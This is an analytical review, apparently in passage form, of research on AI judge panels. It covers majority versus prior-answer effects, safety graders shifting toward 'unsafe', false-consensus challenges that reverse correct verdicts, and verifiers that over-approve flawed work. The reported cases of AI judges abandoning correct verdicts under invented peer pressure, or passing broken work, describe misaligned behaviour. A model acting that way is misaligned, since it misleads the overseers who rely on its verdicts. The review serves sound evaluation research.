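All four models converged after discussion, but discussion doesn't explain the convergence of two of them. Claude Opus 5 converged just as much in the control, where it answered alone, and copies of Claude Sonnet 5 ended up closer together in the control than after discussion. The control also removed the task of writing statements, so comparing the two conditions doesn't isolate the effect of reading others' opinions.

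These groups included opinions on both sides, so they test convergence better than they test group polarization. The closest result to polarization came when Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues gave copies of GPT-4.1 firm opposing opinions, and the average of the copies that favoured subsidies moved from +0.67 to +0.91. But GPT-4.1's opinions also became more spread out when it answered alone in the other experiment, so discussion may not have caused this shift. No group of any model polarized from a neutral start.

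## Do AI judges follow the majority or their model's usual answer?

The majority in the first vote is a better-supported predictor of an AI panel's final verdict than the model's usual answer, which is the verdict it gives most often when it judges alone. This is especially true when the majority is large. The usual answer probably matters most when the first vote is close, or when researchers have given the judges opinions that the model would not normally express.

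### When the predictors disagree

The two predictors usually agree on a panel of identical models that choose their own first answers, because the first votes are a sample of the model's usual answers. If a model labels a post "unsafe" 90% of the time, a majority of five copies will vote "unsafe" more than 99% of the time, and a final verdict of "unsafe" will fit both predictors. If the model says "unsafe" only 70% of the time, the majority will vote "safe" in 16% of panels, and only those panels can show which predictor is better.

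Researchers get more of these cases by assigning opinions to the judges. They might tell three judges that a claim is true and two that it is false, whatever the model would otherwise say. If the judges see this instruction every round, one who resists the majority may only be obeying the prompt. Judges who see it only once are freer to return to their usual answer.

### Minorities in panels of three and seven

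Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had judges choose between a true and a false statement on little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. They used the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every message to a model, to assign each judge a true or false general belief about the subject, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

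Each judge answered alone, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Each judge's second answer counts as its first judgement here, because the judges had not yet seen each other's answers. The panel then deliberated for three rounds, in which the judges shared their main points, replied to each other and gave a final verdict. The assigned beliefs always split two to one in panels of three and four to three in panels of seven.

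In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer during deliberation, compared with 8.2% of judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. In the panels that needed a consensus, the side that was ahead before deliberation won about nine times out of ten, close to the success rate of first-ballot majorities in juries.

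Without a re-ask control, we can't tell how many minority judges would have changed their answers anyway. The 8.2% of majority judges who changed theirs gives a rough estimate, but it may be too low, because seeing others agree could have made those judges steadier. Still, the 17-point difference between the two groups is hard to explain without some influence from the majority. That influence was limited, since three quarters of minority judges kept their answers when the panel didn't have to agree.

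The experiment also says something about the model's usual answer. With no assigned belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement about 85% of the time before reading the debate. If its usual answer had a strong pull, minority judges who were wrong should have switched more readily than minority judges who were right. In panels of identical judges, the opposite happened:

| Panel | Minority judges who left the right answer | Minority judges who left the wrong answer |
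|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong answers may have been more persuasive, or that the judges with false beliefs may have followed their instructions more firmly. The difference in the panels of three copies was not statistically significant, so there may be nothing to explain. But the results show no sign that these judges were returning to the model's usual answer, possibly because the system prompt prevented it.

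### Mixed panels

The mixed panels drew their judges at random from GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. In these panels, minority judges who were wrong switched to the majority's answer more often than those who were right. The difference between mixed panels and panels of identical judges was statistically significant for panels of seven but not for panels of three.

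In mixed panels of seven, the share of correct answers rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during deliberation. In panels of seven identical judges, it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance.

This rise in accuracy could come from judges moving toward their model's usual answer or from judges following the majority. All five models chose the true statement 85% to 93% of the time when they had no assigned belief, which fits the first explanation. The second is also possible because many judges in the mixed panels had not accepted the false belief in their instructions. Even when four of the seven judges had a false belief in their prompt, 53.3% of answers were correct before deliberation. Most votes on such a panel could therefore be correct, and following that majority would also raise accuracy.

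Each judge on the mixed panels also had a persona with demographic traits such as a religion and a political affiliation, while the identical judges had no personas. The improvement could come from the variety of models, the personas, or both.

Mixed panels may also behave differently because their members respond differently to wording. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that safety judges from four developers agreed with each other on 63% to 88% of first verdicts, depending on the pair. When the safety policy was reworded without changing its meaning, the judges changed their verdicts on largely different items. For every pair, both judges changed their verdicts on fewer than a fifth of the items where at least one did. A mixed panel therefore has no single usual answer, and one choice of wording is unlikely to move all its members at once. However, these judges were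 reacting to reworded policies, and arguments from peers might have more uniform effects.

### Matching the model's direct answer

The main evidence that AI judges follow their model's usual answer comes from *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The study used 1,044 questions about news stories and 710 ethical dilemmas that had divided human readers, taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each agent received some of the facts and a position, "yes" or "no", and wrote a post defending that position. Over three rounds, the agents read each other's posts and updated their views.

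The prompts for those rounds included the agent's previous post but did not repeat its assigned position, so these agents were freer than Carro and colleagues' judges to return to the model's usual answer.

Wan and colleagues compared the final majority with the answer the same model gave when it worked alone with all the facts. The ranges in the table cover three arrangements of who could read whose posts.

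| Model | Match on ethical dilemmas | Match on news questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 72–76% | 73–75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68–71% | 59–66% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 66–69% | 70–73% |

Most of the match rates are between 65% and 76%, and Wan and colleagues conclude that the final consensus is anchored in the model's prior tendency. These rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because some matches would happen by chance. Two unrelated yes-or-no answers match half the time if each is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and more often if both lean the same way. If the model and the panels each answered "yes" to 80% of the questions, they would match on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them by chance. The comparison also doesn't test how often the consensus matches the majority of the assigned positions, so it can't show whether that majority or the model's usual answer is the better predictor.

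Wan and colleagues also tested dilemmas on which nearly all human readers agreed and the model gave the accepted answer when it judged alone. Panels reached a different answer in 19.2% of these cases, so the model's usual answer did not always predict the verdict, even on easy questions where that answer should be firmest.

The panels may have strayed because they lost track of the facts. When GPT-4.1 agents discussed the news and could all read each other's posts, 68% of the facts that mattered most to the question had disappeared from their posts after three rounds, compared with 19% when each agent revised its post alone. The facts that remained tended to be more general. An agent with few specifics left might fall back on the model's general attitude or on what the other agents say, so the loss of facts could strengthen either predictor.

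A single agent can sometimes persuade the majority. In another test, Wan and colleagues gave one agent false information and a position opposite to everyone else's. In the worst condition, 82.4% of the other agents moved to its side. This is consistent with persuasive-arguments theory, because the lone agent had something new to say. The model's usual answer might also have helped the lone agent, if the others had started with a position the model doesn't normally take.

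### Movement with and without discussion

A re-ask control can separate the influence of peers from a model's tendency to drift back to its usual answer. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues ran one with ten copies of a model, five with personas firmly in favour of electric car subsidies and five with personas firmly against them. The group was evenly split, so it had no majority to follow at the start.

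Without discussion, every copy of all five models stayed on its assigned side for 20 rounds. With discussion, the models differed greatly. The table shows how far the average copy had moved by the end, on a scale from −1 to +1.

| Model | Movement without discussion | Movement with discussion | Copies still on their own side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.11 | 0.17 | 100% |
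| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.16 | 0.33 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 60% |

Repeated questioning alone can't explain why copies of Claude Opus 5 changed sides, since none did so in the control. They might have been compromising with the other side, or discussion might have weakened the persona's influence and moved them toward the model's usual answer. The distances in the table fit either explanation.

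In the same researchers' experiment with less committed personas, copies of Claude Opus 5 converged even without discussion, as they would if each were returning to a similar usual answer. Discussions between copies of Gemini 3.7 Flash also gave evidence of a usual answer. In four of five runs, the formula that best fitted the copies' opinions had them all drifting toward a fixed point slightly against subsidies, rather than toward each other's opinions. But a different formula fitted best when the topic was a four-day working week, so this may not be a general trait of the model.

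These were opinions about policy, and a judge with a rubric may behave differently. A forecast should be specific to the model, because with the same prompt and the same five-five split, GPT-4.1 never changed sides and Claude Opus 5 did so many times.

### When can a minority overturn a wrong majority?

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, propose a mathematical model of when discussion can rescue a panel whose majority is wrong. Each judge has a private answer and a public one, and sees only the others' public answers. In each round, a judge who privately disagrees with the visible majority does one of two things:

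- With probability *c*, the judge withholds its dissent and states the majority's answer. It then adopts that answer privately with probability *a*.
- Otherwise, the judge states its own answer. It may then reconsider, with a probability equal to ρ times the share of the others who disagree with it. A judge who reconsiders ends up with the right answer with probability *r*.

Judges who agree with the majority always say so, and they can also reconsider if they see dissent.

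Suppose almost everyone is wrong and a few judges are right. Silence shrinks the minority, because in each round a right judge gives in and adopts the wrong answer with probability *ca*. Open dissent can enlarge it. For each right judge who speaks up, an average of ρr wrong judges are won over, but the right judge also reconsiders and goes wrong with probability ρ(1 − r). The net gain is

γ = ρr − ρ(1 − r) = ρ(2r − 1)

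A share 1 − *c* of right judges speak up, so each round multiplies the minority by roughly

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

This is greater than 1, and the minority grows, only if *c* is below the critical rate

c* = γ / (γ + a)

For example, if *a* = 0.5, ρ = 1 and r = 0.8, then γ is 0.6 and the critical rate is about 0.55. In the first rounds, the minority grows by 27% if judges withhold dissent 30% of the time and shrinks by 17% if they withhold it 70% of the time. If judges never adopt what they say to please the majority, *a* is zero and a minority can recover unless they always withhold dissent. If reconsidering is no better than tossing a coin, γ is zero and the minority can't recover.

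The formula assumes a large group in which each judge sees at least three others, so it doesn't cover panels of three. It also differs from Okawa's threshold, above which a panel can get stuck on either option, because here reconsidering favours one answer.

The algebra holds whether or not that answer is correct. If judges who reconsidered tended to return to their model's usual answer, *r* would be the probability of choosing it, and the same formula would show when a minority with the usual answer could overturn the majority. This would combine the two predictors in one equation, but Mansuri and colleagues did not test this extension.

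The main tests of the original version used hiring panels of five AI agents choosing between two candidates. A shared briefing favoured the weaker candidate by three points to one, but the agents' private notes, taken together, showed that the other was stronger. In each of three rounds, the agents made a public recommendation and could disclose one note. They were also asked separately for a private answer, which they were told nobody else would see.

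Across nine models, the further *c* was above the critical rate, the less discussion improved on the first majority vote. Asking agents for honest dissent lowered *c*, and asking them to value cohesion raised it. Turning off a model's step-by-step reasoning lowered *a* and increased the gain from discussion. The main pattern also appeared in two other sets of tasks, including medical diagnoses, but was unclear in a third that required agents to combine facts from several documents.

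Forcing every agent to state the majority's answer nearly eliminated the gain, which suggests that withholding private answers causes harm. Forbidding agents to withhold them helped only one of four models, GPT-4o mini, because the other three already gave the same answers in public as in private.

That result points to a problem with the measurements. Mansuri and colleagues count an agent as withholding dissent if its last private answer differed from the majority's and it now states the majority's answer. An agent convinced by a newly disclosed note would meet this definition. It would also count as having adopted the majority's answer, because its new private answer would match. So *c* and *a* partly measure persuasion, and a high *a* may just mean that a model's public and private answers agree.

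The model also underestimated how often panels recovered from a wrong majority. Those recoveries happened when hidden notes were revealed. The equations don't include this, and a forecaster who knows only the votes will also miss the recoveries.

### Verdicts under challenge

An AI judge can give the same answer consistently, even if that answer is easy to change. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on borderline cases of harmful content, AI-written text and political answers. When they repeated the question, added meaningless text or swapped the order of two arguments, each model changed only 2% to 9% of its verdicts on average.

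The researchers then challenged the verdicts for up to ten turns. When they falsely claimed that three independent reviewers all disagreed, judges had reversed 25% to 71% of their yes-or-no verdicts by the end, depending on the task. Claude 4.6 Opus changed the fewest verdicts on repetition, at 2%, but changed 44% under sustained pressure.

Of these challenges, the false consensus is the most like a majority vote. It was also the most effective on the first turn, when it reversed 32% of yes-or-no verdicts, compared with 19% for a counterargument and 14% for an expression of mild doubt. An invented majority can therefore change judges' verdicts even when no other judge has looked at the case.

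*Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Judges changed 1% of their verdicts when the judgment was repeated and none when neutrally asked to reconsider, but they reversed 49% when a challenge argued against their first verdict. Together, the two sets of results suggest that a forecaster can't tell how well a judge will resist its peers from how consistently it answers on its own.

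In both works, most reversals also made the judgement worse. In *Jagged Judges*, 56% to 63% of the reversals under scripted challenges moved away from the correct label. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, 64% of the reversals that could be checked made the judgement worse, but 67% of the first verdicts had agreed with human judgements. If judges had reversed yes-or-no verdicts at random, about 67% of the reversals would have been harmful. The high share of harmful reversals therefore doesn't show that the judges were especially receptive to bad arguments.

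These rates are probably too high for ordinary panels. The challenges always opposed the judge's first verdict, whereas a real panel usually includes some peers who agree with it. The cases in *Jagged Judges* were also deliberately difficult. On an unfiltered sample from one safety dataset, reversal rates under scripted challenges were 5 to 13 percentage points lower.

The most useful finding for forecasting is that judges reversed their verdicts less often on items where more of the nine models had agreed before any challenge. The correlation between agreement and reversals averaged −0.59 and was negative in all 84 combinations of task and challenge. A judge's consistency when given the same item repeatedly was a weaker predictor, with an average correlation of 0.42 in magnitude. A lopsided first vote therefore shows which side has the majority and suggests that the case is clear enough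 for judges to keep their verdicts.

### Which predictor to use

When judges choose between two options, the majority in the first vote predicts the outcome better than the model's usual answer does if that majority is large or the panel must reach a consensus. Minority judges switch more often than majority judges, and verdicts are hardest to shift in the cases that produce large majorities.

A one-vote majority deserves less trust than a larger one. If five copies of a model vote three to two for "safe", but the same model outputs "unsafe" in 14 of 20 separate runs, the first vote was probably an unlucky sample. The 20 runs provide a reasonable second forecast, and when the two forecasts disagree, confidence in both should be low. No experiment described here has shown which forecast is more accurate for such panels, because none let identical judges choose their own answers and then compared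 the two forecasts on the cases where they differed.

A forecaster should give a model's usual answer more weight when the prompt assigns judges a position once and lets them abandon it than when the system prompt repeats the position in every round. For a panel of different models, the forecaster needs each model's usual answer, and the first votes give a rough estimate of these.

Neither predictor works well when one judge knows something important that the others don't. In Mansuri and colleagues' hiring panels, the first majority could favour the wrong candidate because the decisive notes were still private. The outcome then depended on whether anyone disclosed them.

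## Do AI safety graders move more easily toward "unsafe" than toward "safe"?

Some AI safety graders move much more easily toward "unsafe" than toward "safe", but others move equally easily in both directions or hardly at all. The main evidence comes from Hu and Qu, whose safety panel raised more false alarms even when the six peers present were silent. When simulated peers disagreed with the models' verdicts, the models switched to "unsafe" 75.3% of the time and to "safe" only 16.8% of the time. Models that check whether work is correct tend to approve too much, so AI judges don't have a general bias toward harshness.

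### Pushing six models in both directions

The six models have publicly downloadable weights and range from 7 to 32 billion parameters. They judged 200 items from each of six datasets, including chatbot exchanges, requests that only sound dangerous, descriptions of everyday actions, and offensive dialogue. Each model labelled an item "safe" or "unsafe" alone, then read a short message and labelled the item again. In the main conditions, the message listed six named peers who all gave the same verdict without reasons. In the control, the six peers abstained.

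Hu and Qu measured switches from each model's answer in the control, where the peers abstained. If a model said "safe" in the control, they checked whether it said "unsafe" when the peers said "unsafe", and vice versa. The table covers the three datasets on which they tested both directions. The case counts include repeated runs.

| Model | Switched to "unsafe" | Switched to "safe" |
|---|---|---|
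| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% of 423 cases | 18.4% of 1,377 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.4% of 663 | 1.6% of 1,126 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% of 24 | 0% of 1,776 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.1% of 861 | 95.6% of 939 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10.5% of 733 | 17.2% of 1,067 |
| OLMo-2-7B | no cases | 0% of 1,800 |

Only Llama and Mistral clearly show the asymmetry. The smaller Qwen model followed the peers almost regardless of what they said, and the larger one mostly ignored them. Gemma and OLMo called nearly everything "unsafe" as soon as six silent peers were present, which left almost no "safe" verdicts to change. These two models account for 44% of the cases in the last column but less than 1% of those in the middle one. Without them, the rate of switching to "safe" rises from 16.8% to about 30% and the rate of switching to "unsafe" stays at 75%, so the gap is smaller but still large.

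Verdicts changed more often when more peers said "unsafe". Among harmless items that it had first judged safe, Qwen2.5-7B changed its verdict on 6% when no peer said "unsafe", 29% when one did, and 91% when all six did. Even in obvious cases, where the models had rated harmless items 0 out of 10 for severity, they changed 85.7% of their "safe" verdicts. Later telling Qwen2.5-7B to think independently restored only 44% of the verdicts it had changed.

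Other messages could make some of the same models more lenient. Llama had resisted six casual opinions in favour of "safe", but it reversed 75.8% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts when a single senior reviewer confidently declared the harmful item safe. Gemma and Qwen2.5-32B reversed about a third, and Mistral and OLMo reversed none.

### How a vote amplifies a shared shift

Majority voting amplifies a shift that most members share. Hu and Qu's panel flags an item when at least four of its six models vote to flag it. The table shows how often the panel would flag harmless items if its models erred independently and at the same rate.

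| Each model's false-alarm rate | Panel's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 30% | 7% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 70% | 74% |

A message that raises the individual false-alarm rate from 50% to 70% more than doubles the panel's rate. When the individual rate is below about 65%, the panel raises fewer false alarms than its average member, and above that it raises more.

The real panel crossed this point. When peers were silent, the average model flagged 56.5% of harmless items as unsafe, and the panel flagged 43.0%. When peers wrongly said "unsafe", the average model flagged 87.5%, and the panel flagged every harmless item in all six datasets.

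If all six models were equally error-prone, a rate of 87.5% for each would give a panel rate of 97%. The panel reached 100% because its members differed. For example, five models that flag everything and a sixth that flags a quarter of items also average 87.5%, but the five always outvote the sixth. In this panel, Qwen2.5-32B seems to have been the model that flagged less often than the rest.

The same arithmetic explains why the panel seldom became too lenient. When the peers wrongly called harmful items safe, the average model's miss rate rose from 8.2% to 22.1%, but the panel's rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%. Qwen2.5-7B made about two thirds of the switches to "safe" in the table of models, and one model can't outvote five. The average shift is therefore a poor guide to the panel's shift, which depends on whether enough members to win the vote move in the same direction.

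### From scripted peers to a real panel

A real panel would rarely see the message that produced 100% false alarms, because what its members read would depend on their own verdicts. Based on the models' solo votes, at least half the panel would have started the discussion at "safe" on nearly four in five harmless items. The experiment shows what happens after a unanimous mistake, but it doesn't measure how often discussion leads to one.

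Models also conform more when their peers are unanimous. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, gave 23 open models general-knowledge questions. After seeing four peers agree on a wrong answer, the models adopted it on 22.8% of the questions they had answered correctly alone. The rate fell to 15.3% when one peer gave the right answer instead. The rate also varied between models, from 1.8% to 83.7%, so an average over six models depends heavily on which six a researcher picks.

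The models may not have been responding to peers at all. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested six small open models on factual and reasoning questions, using a prompt that repeated a wrong answer six times without attributing it to anyone. The models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when they were just asked again. Attributing the repeated answer to six numbered people lowered this to 57.4%. If safety verdicts work the same way, a discussion transcript could shift a panel just by repeating a word, and so could a summary that repeats the leading verdict.

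Systems in which agents actually argue don't show a consistent shift toward "unsafe". He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aetheria*, built a moderation system in which a strict agent and a lenient agent debate before an arbiter decides. They also tested the arbiter without the debate. Their accuracy figures imply how many items each version flagged:

| Items | Actually harmful | Flagged without debate | Flagged after debate |
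|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 50% | 40% | 49% |
| Images | 49% | 78% | 46% |
| Text with an image | 43% | 67% | 44% |

Debate made the system harsher on text and more lenient on images. In both cases, the share of items it flagged moved closer to the share that were harmful. Longer debates didn't make it harsher. On items that combined text with an image, the system caught 88% of harmful cases after one round and 87% after three. However, the arbiter had instructions to call ambiguous cases safe, which may have limited any shift toward "unsafe". The debaters also had assigned roles, so the comparison doesn't show how judges with their own opinions would shift.

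Many evaluations of debate don't show which direction the errors go. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, a critic and a defender argued before a judge, all using the small model Qwen3-14B. The system's agreement with human labels was 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.55 for an earlier multi-agent design using the same model. This measure doesn't distinguish errors toward "unsafe" from errors toward "safe".

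### Judges that approve too readily

AI judges are usually too lenient when they check whether work is correct. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (*Beyond Consensus*, 2025) had 14 models check feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Most of the checkers accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback, 83.8%.

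Majority voting didn't help, because most of the 14 models favoured approval. Their majority vote caught just 19.2% of the invalid feedback. It would have caught even less if the models hadn't shared mistakes, because 14 independent judges who each caught 25% would catch only about 4% by majority.

Jain and colleagues got better results by rejecting feedback whenever at least four models objected. This rule caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. They needed human labels to choose the threshold of four, so another panel might need a different one.

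Newer models still approve too much. *QEDBENCH* (2026) tested graders of university-level mathematical proofs and reported a "leniency rate" of 38.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro and 74.8% for Llama 4 Maverick. It attributes this to graders rewarding proofs that look authoritative even when the logic is broken. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-5.5 accepted 12.7% of mathematical answers that a stricter procedure rejected, and rejected only 0.1% that the procedure accepted. The procedure was sometimes wrong, and a closer look at a sample of the disagreements put GPT-5.5's excess approvals at about 4.0% of all answers. Some of these were unfinished solutions that GPT-5.5 credited for their reasoning.

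None of these judges deliberated, so the results show their initial leaning but not which way discussion would move them. A panel of such judges would still start with most of its votes for approval.

### Why "unsafe" might be the easier verdict

Part of the asymmetry may come from the answer format. In Hu and Qu's safety experiment, "unsafe" was always option A and began with "Yes". A model that tends to choose the first option or say yes would look too harsh in that experiment and could look too lenient when asked whether an answer is valid.

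*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested the same six models without peers and provides some support for this. OLMo leaned strongly toward "safe", missing 54% of harmful items and flagging only 10% of harmless ones. Yet in the peer experiment, it called every item "unsafe" after six peers abstained, which is hard to attribute to ordinary caution. When Hu swapped the letters of the two options, Gemma and OLMo reversed their direction of error in four of six tests. The other two models in that check kept the same direction, so a preference for a letter can't explain every result.

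The task itself could also matter, because models aren't always easier to move in one direction than the other. On Hu and Qu's factual and reasoning questions, repeating the right answer corrected 63.1% of wrong answers, while repeating a wrong answer overturned a similar share of right ones (66.5%). Something about the safety task or its prompt may therefore have made Llama and Mistral harder to move toward "safe" than toward "unsafe".

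Safety training could explain a lean toward "unsafe", but the evidence is mixed. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a model might learn to treat any hint of danger as decisive. Yet when Hu tested four models trained specifically to moderate content, they raised fewer false alarms on average than the general-purpose models did. Two of them also missed many harmful items, with Llama Guard 3 missing 34.5% and ShieldGemma 50.2%. Other kinds of training can also change a model's lean. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, but a version trained to reason before answering flagged only 17%. To isolate the effect of safety training, researchers would have to push the same model toward both "safe" and "unsafe", before and after that training.

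The cost of a miss offers a more precise explanation. Suppose a miss is λ times as costly as a false alarm. A judge who thinks an item is harmful with probability p should flag it when the expected cost of passing it, λp, exceeds the expected cost of flagging it, 1 − p. That happens when

p > 1 / (1 + λ)

If a miss is ten times as costly, the judge should flag anything with more than a 9% chance of being harmful.

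Suppose two judges with this 9% threshold assess the same item. One estimates a 5% chance that it is harmful and rates it "safe", while the other estimates 50% and rates it "unsafe". Each then receives the opposite opinion from its peers and gives it the same weight, enough to change the odds of harm by a factor of four. The first judge's estimate rises from 5% to 17%, which changes its verdict to "unsafe". The second's falls from 50% to 20%, which is still above the threshold, so its verdict stays the same. For human juries, the reasonable-doubt standard could have the opposite effect, making it easier to move toward acquittal.

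*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models weigh costs this way. Four models, three of which were also in Hu and Qu's panel, rated 768 patients as at high or low risk of diabetes. With no costs in the prompt, the models rated 51% to 72% of the patients without diabetes as high-risk, so they already leaned toward caution.

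The researchers then told the models that missing a patient was anywhere from one twentieth as bad to twenty times as bad as a false alarm, using three wordings. A model that took this into account should have said "high" more readily the worse a miss was relative to a false alarm. This happened in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording, both with larger models and the original wording.

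These results make it unlikely that the models in Hu and Qu's panel were judging how bad a miss would be in each case. Training could still have given some of them a fixed tendency toward caution. If so, telling a panel that false alarms are a serious problem may do little to change which way it shifts.

### Newer models

Hu and Qu also tested four OpenAI models on about 40 harmless items from each of three datasets. The table gives the share of "safe" verdicts that became "unsafe" after six peers said "unsafe". When the peers abstained, the share stayed below 10%.

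| Model | Changed to "unsafe", by dataset |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% on all three |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% to 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8% to 20% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12% to 58% |

GPT-5.4 mini, the newest model (March 2026), gave in more often than GPT-4.1 mini on two of the datasets, so a later release date doesn't guarantee more resistance. Hu and Qu did not push these models toward "safe", so the results don't show whether "unsafe" was the easier direction. When the two newer models judged alone in Hu's tests, both leaned toward "safe". GPT-5.4 mini missed 19% of harmful items and flagged 10% of harmless ones, while GPT-4.1 mini missed 25% and flagged 6%.

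None of the experiments described here pushed a frontier model in both directions on safety cases, so the gap between 75.3% and 16.8% is not a reliable forecast for a panel of the strongest current models. On other tasks, *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested moved toward other participants' answers when they were close to its own, but answers far from its own had a negligible effect. Ten participants were often no more persuasive than five.

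If safety grading follows the same pattern, a frontier judge that rates a post as clearly harmless should tend to keep that rating when its peers rate the post unsafe. On a severity scale, however, the judge might raise its score a little at a time if each peer's score is slightly higher.

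## Does a strict judge outweigh a lenient one?

When a strict AI judge and a lenient one discuss their scores, they usually settle closer to the strict judge's score. In the main experiment on such pairs, their scores ended about 80% of the way from the lenient judge's usual score to the strict judge's on essays, and 71% of the way on summaries. The shift toward the strict judge varied a lot between models, and two of the six didn't show it.

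Designers give judges different roles so that they don't all repeat the same opinion. *When AIs Judge AIs*, a 2025 survey, describes an early system called ChatEval, in which debate helped less when every judge had the same persona. Later systems added a devil's advocate to look for faults in another judge's score. Pairing a strict judge with a lenient one is a simple version of this, and a designer might expect the two to balance out.

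### Two judges, four rounds

In *Beyond Consensus: Downward Bias and Role Asymmetry*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a strict judge outweighs a lenient one. Pairs of AI judges scored 600 Korean essays and 700 English summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 on criteria such as organization and fluency. Both judges in a pair were copies of the same model. The six models were GPT-4o mini, three sizes of Gemma 3 and two sizes of Qwen 3.5.

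For essays, the strict judge had to assume the text was flawed and give no more than 3 on any criterion without specific evidence of quality. The lenient judge had to give at least 3 unless there was an obvious flaw. After scoring alone, each judge saw the other's scores and reasons and could revise its own. They repeated this step until they had done it four times. The pair's verdict was the average of their final scores.

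The controls included each role alone, a single judge with no assigned role, and two neutral judges who held the same kind of discussion. In another version, the strict and lenient judges saw each other's reasons but not each other's scores. The table gives the average score in each condition. The lenient judge's averages are derived from its reported distance from the human scores.

| Who scored | Essays | Summaries |
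|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.486 | 4.285 |
| Single judge | 3.345 | 3.935 |
| Lenient judge alone | 3.572 | 4.228 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.733 | 3.672 |
| Strict and lenient judges after discussion | 2.900 | 3.831 |
| The same pair with scores hidden | 2.767 | 3.667 |
| Two neutral judges after discussion | 3.249 | 3.964 |

After discussion, the pair of strict and lenient judges scored essays 0.589 points below the human scores and summaries 0.454 below. The midpoint of the two judges' scores when working alone was 0.334 below on essays and 0.335 below on summaries. That midpoint is a good estimate of the pair's average first judgement, because the judges working alone had the same instructions as the pair had in its opening round. Discussion therefore made the pair harsher by about 0.25 points on essays and 0.12 on summaries.

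The lenient judge moved more than the strict one. By the last round, the two judges' essay scores differed by an average of 0.18, so each judge's average must have been within 0.09 of the pair's 2.90. The lenient judge therefore came down by at least 0.58 points, while the strict judge went up by at most 0.26. On summaries, the lenient judge came down by at least 0.36 and the strict judge went up by at most 0.20.

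Discussion between neutral judges had little effect on average. They scored essays 0.10 points lower than the single judge did, and summaries 0.03 points higher. Differences in prompt wording could also explain these small gaps. The experiment didn't test whether a strict or lenient judge would change its score when asked to reconsider alone. But the neutral judges also had four chances to revise, so repeated questioning probably doesn't explain the larger shift in the strict and lenient pair.

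### How strong is each prompt?

Song and colleagues argue that the lenient prompt had only about a tenth of the strict prompt's effect, measured as the distance from human scores. On essays, the strict judge scored 0.754 points below the human raters and the lenient judge scored 0.086 above them. On summaries, both judges scored below the human raters, the strict one by 0.613 points and the lenient one by 0.057.

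That comparison mixes the effect of the prompt with the model's ordinary severity. Even without a role, the single judge scored essays 0.141 points lower than the human raters did, and summaries 0.350 points lower. As with any shift, the choice of baseline matters, and the single judge is a better one for measuring what a role prompt adds:

| Effect of the prompt | Essays | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
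| Strict | 0.61 harsher | 0.26 harsher |
| Lenient | 0.23 more lenient | 0.29 more lenient |

On essays, the strict prompt still shifted scores nearly three times as much as the lenient one. On summaries, the lenient prompt shifted them slightly more. The baseline for summaries isn't quite neutral either, because the single judge's instructions called it "strict and consistent". Relative to the two neutral judges, the prompts shifted summary scores about equally, with the strict one lowering them by 0.29 and the lenient one raising them by 0.26.

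The result about discussion doesn't depend on the choice of baseline. The midpoint and the pair's final score are both averages on the same scale, so changing the baseline moves them equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged. The summaries are the clearest evidence that the strict judge has more influence in discussion, because the two prompts had similar effects on judges working alone, but the pair still ended closer to the strict judge.

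The rules in the prompts may explain their difference in strength on essays. The single judge's average was above 3, so a rule against scores above 3 without evidence would affect many essays, while a rule against scores below 3 would affect fewer. A different pair of strict and lenient prompts could easily have a different balance of strength.

### Agreement without accuracy

Results differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. The table gives the results on essays when each model played both roles. The error is the root-mean-square difference from the human scores, which gives extra weight to large misses.

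| Model | Pair's average score, first to last round | Final gap between the judges | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.08 → 2.45 | 0.213 | 1.207 |
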